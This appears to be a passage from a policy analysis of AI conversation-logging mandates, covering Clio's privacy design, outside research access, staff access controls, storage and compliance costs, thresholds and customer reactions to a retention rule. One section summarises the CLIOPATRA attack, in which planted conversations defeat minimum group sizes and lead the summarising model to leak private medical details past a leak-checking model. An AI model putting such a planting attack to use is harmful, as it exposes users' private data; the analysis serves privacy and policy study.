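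Clio protects privacy by leaving out rare activity, so it would miss a single extreme case of misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This version uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. A law that permitted "privacy-preserving analysis" without defining it could cover both versions, although only the research version conceals individual users.

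### The dispute over Clio's privacy

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio running on the researchers' own machines. The attacker plants conversations designed to join the same group as the target's and to make the summarising model repeat private details. The planted conversations count towards the minimum group size, so that minimum no longer protects the target. The targets were artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, the attacker could recover the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target conversations, and was almost never wrong when confident. The model meant to catch leaks missed major ones.

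Anthropic commissioned its own test before publishing research data in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of model credits to try to identify users from the published descriptions. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

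That test didn't cover the planting attack. Anthropic considers planting impractical because the company announces a study's dates only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could know the design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

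Random sampling is probably a better defence than this exchange suggests. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker can get about 50 planted conversations into the sample by sending 50,000, but the target's conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. If the target discussed an illness in 100 separate conversations, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. This protection would disappear if a mandate let investigators run the tool on the whole archive. The 65 per cent figure would then be a more relevant warning, though it comes from artificial chats and the rate fell when the researchers analysed larger collections.

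Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise so that one person's data can barely change the published result, whatever anyone else contributes. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to written descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues point to a newer system, Urania, that offers formal privacy guarantees. The noise that hides individuals would also hide a handful of victims, so this approach suits researchers better than incident investigators.

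### What outside researchers were allowed to see

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, METR and research teams at Stanford and Oxford each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers chose the questions and could publish findings unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic ran the analysis and checked every description of a group of conversations before sharing it. In each study it changed or removed fewer than 5 per cent of these descriptions, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. The studies excluded business and API customers, so they tested the method on a different population from the one a logging mandate would cover.

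Nobody could read the conversations to check whether the categories were right. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded question had distorted them. Anthropic also warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however trivial. A regulator relying on such a tool could conclude that misuse is common when most of the reported misuse resulted from the wording of the question. Letting a few authorised people read a small random sample of the conversations would reveal such errors with limited loss of privacy.

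Anthropic made the final decision about what to share. This is reasonable in a voluntary pilot, but someone else would need to decide in a study meant to hold the company to account. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive even with three partners it already knew.

### Anthropic's rules for its own staff

Under a rule introduced in June 2026, Anthropic keeps readable logs from its strongest models for 30 days and promises to limit who sees them. Automated systems check the stored data. Anthropic states that by default none of its staff can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after the automated systems flag something. Each access goes into a log that reviewers can't suppress or change. Eligible customers can also receive records of access.

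Compared with the seven steps above, the design is strong on logging and deletion and vaguer on the rest:

- The phrase "for example" leaves open what else, besides a flag, can justify opening a conversation.
- Anthropic approves its reviewers, but the policy doesn't require a separate person to approve each access.
- Customers who don't receive the access records have no promise of notice when a reviewer reads their data.
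- The policy calls the access log "tamper-proof" and rules out changes by reviewers, but doesn't mention the administrators who run the system. It also doesn't explain whether an outsider holds a copy of the fingerprints, or whether the log uses a hash chain at all.

Anthropic published a technical white paper, and in July its policy page referred readers to it for the threat model and privacy controls. By October the page no longer mentioned the paper. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analyst's note on the launch, reports that the paper covers how Anthropic uses and protects the data and when it keeps data longer than 30 days. Forrester also reports that Anthropic promised not to use the data for training or anything other than safety.

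No outside audit of these staff controls appears to be public. The Imperial College test concerned published research data, and Anthropic excluded its general handling of user data and the security of its infrastructure. Customers have to take the company's word that the controls work as described. The controls may well work, and because the company has described them in writing, customers and regulators can hold it to them. A mandate could test the most important promise directly by requiring an auditor to try to open a record without leaving an entry.

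### The case against exceptional access

Computer scientists have long opposed laws that require investigators to be given a way into protected communications. The best-known statement of this opposition is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson and fourteen co-authors, several of whom helped to invent modern cryptography. They were responding to American and British officials who wanted companies to guarantee access to encrypted messages and devices, an arrangement called exceptional access, and they made three main technical objections.

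One of the report's objections to guaranteed access concerns forward secrecy, the practice of discarding encryption keys soon after use so that someone who steals a key later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require companies to keep those keys or another way to read the messages. Another objection is that access systems add complexity, which produces security flaws, especially in features that engineers have to test in secret. A third is that whoever holds the access keys becomes an attractive target, because one theft could expose everyone. The report also raises a problem of jurisdiction, since other governments will demand access if one has it.

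These objections apply only partly to ordinary API traffic. A messaging company can carry encrypted messages without being able to read them, so requiring it to provide access means creating a way to read them. A model provider normally has to decrypt each prompt to run the model. If it already stores the text for 30 days and has reviewers who can open it, a warrant for one account adds little technical risk.

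The argument about forward secrecy still applies to deleting logs. Deleting a log protects past conversations just as discarding a key does, and a five-year mandate would forbid it. For a customer with zero data retention, the mandate would turn text that existed for a few seconds into a lasting record. The provider could already read the text during those seconds, but the mandate would also expose it to a thief who broke in a year later.

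The risk from complexity depends on how officials get the records. If a provider's lawyers receive a warrant and its staff extract the files, the provider needs hardly any new software. A government portal that searches every provider's logs automatically would be the kind of system that Abelson and colleagues warned about. Salt Typhoon stole court-order records from telephone companies, which shows that such systems attract spies. Split keys would make a stolen password less useful to an intruder, but the software that checks requests and combines the shares would have its own flaws. The jurisdiction problem would remain in either case, because a provider that can produce logs for an American court can also produce them for a government that wants to identify its critics.

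The 2015 argument applies fully where the provider can't read the traffic, as OpenAI intends with Private Inference. A law requiring the provider to keep readable logs would have to ban this design or force OpenAI to build a way to read the traffic, which would be exceptional access in its original sense. The same is true of logs encrypted under keys that only the customer holds. A legislature could avoid the problem by ordering the customer to keep the log and produce it when a court asks, but this works poorly when the customer is the suspect.

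## Compliance costs and smaller developers

Whether a logging mandate would drive smaller companies out of the market depends mainly on how much of its cost is fixed and how much rises with traffic. Storage costs rise with traffic. The costs of independent approvers, split keys and outside auditors are mostly fixed, because a provider with a hundred customers needs most of them as much as a provider with a million.

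### The storage bill

A provider handling one trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and responses, would produce about 4 terabytes (TB) of text daily, since a token of English takes up about 4 bytes. A five-year log would grow to 7,300 TB. Ordinary cloud storage costs about $0.02 per gigabyte a month. Amazon's list price for S3, its standard storage service, has been $0.021 to $0.023 in its main US region, depending on volume. At $0.02, the full five-year log would cost about $146,000 a month, or $1.75 million a year. A 30-day log would cost $2,400 a month.

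A provider that handles one billion tokens a day would pay $146 a month to store five years of logs, a thousandth of what a provider handling one trillion would pay. Either provider could pay far less by moving old records to archive storage, which costs around $0.001 per gigabyte a month but can take hours to read. Archive storage would work for investigating an accident discovered late, but not for software that scans recent traffic.

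Real logs can be much larger or smaller than this because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request. An agent that makes 50 requests, each adding 2,000 tokens, sends the provider 2.55 million tokens for a conversation 100,000 tokens long. Providers generally count repeated tokens when they bill, so a trillion billed tokens already includes the repetition, and storing each passage only once could shrink the log of this traffic about 25 times. If the trillion counts only new text and the provider stores every request whole, the log of this traffic would be about 25 times larger.

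Images take up more storage than text with the same number of tokens. A provider might count a one-megabyte photograph as 1,500 tokens, which would take up only 6 kilobytes as text. If images made up 1 per cent of the trillion tokens, they would add about 6.7 TB a day, more than all the text. The cloud company's price normally includes spare copies within one region, but a full copy in a second region doubles the bill, and a search index adds more.

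When customers hold the logs, they pay for storage. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for keeping logs in the customer's cloud account, but the customer's cloud company bills for storage, reads and writes, and data that leaves its network. Anthropic's Jon Turow told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage, and calculations support this for plain text.

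Checking logs for misuse can cost much more than storing them. Suppose a provider handles a trillion tokens a day and uses a small model that checks text for $0.10 per million tokens. Checking all traffic once would cost $100,000 a day, or $3 million a month, which is about 20 times the monthly bill for storing five years of traffic. Rechecking the latest 30 days of traffic every day would cost $3 million a day. Providers therefore have to use much cheaper classifiers for most of this work, or reread only summaries. A law that required companies to search for misuse across requests would cost them far more than one that only required them to keep records.

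### Costs that stay the same at any size

Other costs hardly depend on traffic. A provider has to secure the archive, answer legal requests and prepare for audits even if the archive is small. For illustration, the table assumes that both providers earn $1 per million tokens and that these tasks cost $1 million a year, which might pay for a few specialists and an outside audit.

| | Larger provider | Smaller provider |
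|---|---|---|
| Traffic per day | 1 trillion tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Revenue per year | $365 million | $365,000 |
| Storage per year, once the five-year log is full | $1.75 million (0.5% of revenue) | $1,750 (0.5% of revenue) |
| Security, legal requests and audits per year | $1 million (0.3% of revenue) | $1 million (274% of revenue) |

Storage costs both companies the same share of revenue. The fixed cost is negligible for the larger company but nearly three times the smaller one's revenue. It falls to 1 per cent of revenue only when a company earns $100 million a year, or processes about 274 billion tokens a day at these prices.

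The $1 million varies somewhat with a provider's size, because a small provider will receive fewer warrants than a large one and might go a year without any. But it still needs a lawyer who knows how to respond to a warrant, and it still faces scheduled audits. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act bill, would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months regardless of how many customers they had, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

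Comparing the cost of logging with revenue exaggerates the burden on well-funded laboratories that have barely started selling. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in existing frontier laws, then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A company that has spent this much on one training run can afford $1 million a year for logging, whatever its sales. The companies that would struggle are those that run, adapt or resell models that someone else trained.

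Storage could also take a larger share of revenue than the table shows. Keeping a million tokens for five years costs about half a cent, which is about 0.5 per cent of revenue if the tokens sell for $1 but nearly 5 per cent if they sell for $0.10. If token prices keep falling faster than storage prices, the longest retention periods will cost the companies that sell the cheapest models the largest share of their revenue.

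A retention rule also creates work for customers. The companies Anthropic consulted said that adding another "trusted data vendor" meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. A start-up with 2,000 business customers might have to do this for each one, however few tokens it used. Customer-held storage avoids much of that work but requires people to review the alerts. Help Net Security points out that the companies that helped design EFS were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval is weak evidence that the design suits small buyers.

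### Evidence from European privacy law

The GDPR, which European authorities began to enforce in May 2018, is the best-studied recent example of a data rule with large fixed costs. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology vendors they used, such as advertising and analytics firms. Shortly after enforcement began, the websites used about 15 per cent fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. A standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

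The mechanism is more relevant to logging than the percentages are. Websites could be liable for a vendor's mistakes, so a well-known vendor probably looked safer. A hospital choosing between two AI providers under a logging mandate might likewise prefer the better-known one, even if the smaller one complied perfectly.

By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Small vendors may have adapted, or websites may have stopped worrying when regulators issued few fines. Strict enforcement of a logging law might therefore have a more lasting effect on concentration.

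*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and finds that the rate at which new apps entered fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left may have had few users or none, so the loss to the public was probably smaller than that share suggests. The fall in new entries is more worrying, because nobody can know in advance which new apps will become popular.

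The GDPR differs from a logging mandate in two ways that limit the comparison. It applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, down to one-person app businesses, whereas a mandate limited to frontier models would reach only a handful of developers that have already paid for enormous training runs. The GDPR also encourages companies to store less data, while a logging mandate would require them to store more. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) uses records from a large cloud company to estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent on average. European firms responded by storing 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones. A small European provider under a logging mandate couldn't respond this way, because it would have to keep the required records and also pay to protect them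 under the GDPR.

### Evidence from the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is closer to a universal log. This central database records every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options, and links them to the customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to create it after the flash crash of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators had taken almost five months to publish a full account of the crash.

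When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the central database would cost about $37 million to $55 million a year to run. By 2024 the annual budget was close to $250 million. The plan was based on tens of billions of records a day, but actual volumes reached hundreds of billions. AI traffic could also exceed forecasts. If the larger provider's traffic started at one trillion tokens a day and doubled every year, its five-year archive would hold about 45 petabytes instead of 7.3 and cost about $900,000 a month.

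The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost the whole industry $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run. Most of this fell on brokers, who had to collect their records and convert them to the required format. The central database's actual budget is a small fraction of that yearly figure. A law that required AI providers to keep their own logs in their own format would therefore avoid most of the expense of making them all report to a government database in a common format.

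The disputes were about money and privacy. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that split the cost between exchanges and the brokers on each side of a trade, but let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers too. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in July 2025. It held that the SEC had not properly considered the effect of letting exchanges pass on their whole share, and had relied on a 2016 economic analysis that no longer matched the costs. In February 2025, after the industry had spent years building a system to hold the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, the SEC dropped the requirement to report them because a breach could expose them.

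The audit trail is also a harder technical task than an AI log would be, because it has to follow one order through several companies and match their clocks closely. An AI provider's log stays in one place, although its text lacks the fixed fields of audit trail records. The lesson about who pays still applies, particularly to any scheme in which small providers share a logging service.

### What thresholds would do

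Exempting companies below a revenue threshold spares those least able to pay the fixed cost of compliance, but a low threshold can discourage growth. At $500 million, the threshold three states use for large developers, an extra $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue, too little to justify turning away customers. At $5 million, the same cost would be 20 per cent of revenue, and companies would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

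However, a high revenue threshold exempts a lot of traffic. The larger provider in the table handles a trillion tokens a day but would be exempt because it earns $365 million a year. The Great American AI Act draft set a lower revenue floor of $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this floor with the state laws because it applied to all frontier developers, not just large ones. Under that draft, a laboratory with billions in capital and no sales could have trained frontier models without any of these duties. The FRONTIER Act bill removed the floor for the most basic duties.

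A revenue threshold also weakens a rule meant to catch misuse, because customers who plan misuse can choose an exempt provider. If exempt companies carried 5 per cent of the traffic, they could carry far more than 5 per cent of the misuse, as long as their models were nearly as capable as those of covered companies. Exempting small manufacturers from a paperwork rule doesn't have this problem, because few customers choose a manufacturer to avoid the paperwork.

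A compute threshold tracks the danger more closely because it depends on the model. It covers a firm that sells a powerful model to dozens of people but not one that sells a modest model to millions. However, it doesn't account for whether the company can afford to comply. If it applied to everyone who runs a covered model, it would include two people who rent a few servers and sell access to a large open-weight model.

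A legislature could apply different thresholds to different duties. Storing a month of logs costs even the smaller provider in the table almost nothing, so the law could require it of anyone who runs a covered model, but require audits and specialist staff only of companies above a revenue threshold. Smaller companies' archives would then be less secure, which is a reason to keep their retention periods short.

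### Shared services, phasing and shorter periods

Small providers could also pay a specialist company to store their logs, control access and answer legal requests. If such a service cost $3 million a year to run and 30 providers shared it equally, each would pay $100,000, still more than a quarter of the smaller provider's revenue. With 300 providers, each would pay $10,000, or less than 3 per cent. A shared service helps the smallest companies only if many providers join, which may take years or a legal requirement.

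Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms already store the retained data for some of Anthropic's customers. A small developer could sell its models through the same platforms and leave storage to them. But Google and Amazon develop competing models, so the mandate would make the small developer more dependent on its rivals. A shared archive would save money by keeping all 300 providers' data in one place, but that would also attract attackers, since one break-in could expose every provider's customers.

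Phasing in duties gives small companies more time to comply, which helps if the tools they need will soon be cheaper. Securities regulators phased in the audit trail, with large brokers reporting from June 2020 and some small ones not until December 2021. By then, suppliers were selling reporting software that the large brokers' business had helped to pay for. Phasing does not reduce costs that stay the same over time, such as an annual audit, and it leaves a known gap in coverage until the grace period ends.

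Shortening the retention period would save the small provider almost nothing. Cutting it from five years to 30 days would reduce the larger provider's storage bill by more than $1.7 million a year, but the smaller one's by less than $2,000. A shorter log would also expose fewer people in a breach and give litigants less to demand. Those are good reasons for a short period, but to lower small companies' costs, a legislator has to require fewer audits and procedures.

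### When another company hosts the model

When other companies run an open-weight model on their own servers and sell access to it, the developer receives none of the traffic, so a logging duty has to apply to the host. Three problems follow:

- The host may not know whether the law covers the model, because the developer may never have published how many training operations it used. A regulator could solve this with a public list of covered models.
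- Hosts compete on price with others running exactly the same model. A host that charges $0.10 per million tokens and pays for five years of logs has to recover nearly 5 per cent of its revenue from customers who can switch to an unregulated host the same afternoon.
- A host can modify the model, for example by training it further or removing safeguards. An investigator would then need the host's records of those changes as well as its traffic.

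A developer that publishes a model's parameters could require logging in the licence. This would cost the developer little, but it may not know who is hosting the model, and suing a small company in another country would rarely be worthwhile. Licence terms could still tell honest hosts which records to keep. If the law made the developer responsible for every host's logs, no developer could comply after publishing the parameters, so in practice developers covered by the law would stop publishing them.

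A customer can also rent bare servers and run the open-weight model on them. The cloud company supplies electricity, chips and a network connection, and normally sees no prompts. If a bank does this for its own staff, the bank is both host and user, and no other company holds a record of the conversations. A legislature could extend the duty to such a bank, but that would regulate how companies use software on servers they control. Few of the arguments for logging a commercial API apply in this case, and the bank's administrators could delete the log if they were the suspects.

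### The customers who declined Claude Fable 5

Microsoft's response to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is some evidence that logging can lose a provider business. In June 2026 Microsoft limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays a Reuters summary of a report in The Verge. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) also describes the limit as reported. The evidence would be stronger if Microsoft had cancelled a contract rather than limited use during a legal review.

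Anthropic says that many companies, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to adopt the models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) makes a stronger claim, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the law, since the GDPR allows a company to keep personal data for a limited time if it has a valid reason. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined the model but gives no number.

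The clearest refusal came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI systems on reasoning puzzles. Its scores are meaningful only if developers haven't seen the puzzles in advance, so it requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention for its private tasks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize buys very little, so the lost revenue was negligible, but the public lost an independent measurement of one of the most capable models available. A logging mandate could likewise deter the outside evaluators that safety policy relies on. An exemption for registered evaluators would prevent this at little risk, as long as they kept their own records.

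Some customers approved of the rule. A copy of Anthropic's June announcement, posted as *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose which endorsements to print, and both companies later showed interest in alternatives. Databricks was an early tester of OpenAI's system for monitoring without retention, and Stripe said it would use EFS to keep its conversation logs in its own cloud environment.

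Anthropic's sales do not suggest serious damage from the retention rule, which began on 9 June. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, though most of it came before the rule. It also reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent in September, which means that customers were spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier. That rate includes growth from both before and after the rule began.

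The third quarter is the better test. Revenue grew 45 per cent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, a slowdown for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists data retention among the possible reasons, along with unpopular versions of Anthropic's Opus models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and a seasonal dip. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects. The retention rule also applied in full for only 12 weeks before Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption, and it never covered Opus. A bank that refused Fable 5 could have used Opus instead, in which case Anthropic lost much less than the bank's whole AI budget.

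Anthropic's decision to change course may be better evidence than any of these figures. It had called retention essential and then spent months building an alternative with more than 100 customers, so it evidently believed the rule was losing it business or soon would. A company with a less popular product would have been less able to risk that loss.

### Whether a common mandate would remove the penalty

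In the August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic expected the commercial damage to be worse if competitors did not adopt the same rule. This suggests an argument for legislation, since customers could not avoid logging by leaving the most cautious provider if every frontier provider had to keep logs. A law would also avoid the antitrust complaint that competitors might face if they agreed privately on a common retention period.

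A logging mandate can reduce the number of customers a provider loses by keeping logs, though not to zero. Suppose two providers have 100 business customers each, and ten of each provider's customers object to anyone keeping their data. If only one provider keeps logs, its ten objectors move to the other, leaving the providers with 90 and 110 customers. If the law makes both keep logs, suppose six of each ten objectors accept the rule and four leave for a system that keeps no logs. Both providers then have 96 customers. The provider that would have kept logs anyway loses four customers instead of ten, and its rival no longer gains customers by not keeping them.

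The mandate has removed the cautious provider's disadvantage against its rival, but eight customers now use models that neither provider monitors. They might run an open-weight model themselves, buy from a provider abroad or use an older model that the law doesn't cover. If the eight are hospitals with strict confidentiality rules, the main loss is that they work with weaker tools. Customers planning misuse have an even stronger reason to leave, so the mandate would be least effective against the people it is meant to catch. This matters less if unlogged models lag far behind logged ones, because both groups would then give up more capability by leaving.

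Some customers would object to logging even if every provider had to do it. ARC Prize would decline any provider that kept its private questions, and a law firm would still owe its clients confidentiality if all its suppliers changed their terms together. A common mandate spreads this problem across the industry without reducing it.

Competition over retention also led to more privacy for customers, since OpenAI's monitoring system and EFS both offered more than the June rule. A law passed in June that required providers to hold the logs themselves would have made both designs unlawful for covered models and given neither company much reason to develop them. If the law instead required that records be kept for a fixed time and that an authorised investigator be able to obtain them, providers could still compete to meet those requirements with more privacy.

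That flexibility would favour large companies. Anthropic designed EFS with the security chiefs of major banks and the three largest cloud companies, and it can give the system away because it earns billions from the models. A provider with $5 million in revenue would probably have to choose between keeping the logs itself, which some customers would not accept, and buying the technology from a larger rival. A publicly funded open-source version would help such a provider more than an exemption, because an exemption wouldn't reassure a bank that wants its suppliers monitored.

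A mandate also protects a cautious company from less cautious competitors only up to the legal minimum. If the law in 2026 had required providers to keep logs for 30 days, Anthropic's rivals would have had to match its rule. But a provider that later decided it needed 90 days to catch slower attacks would still have to ask its customers to accept the other 60, and its competitors could promise them a shorter period.
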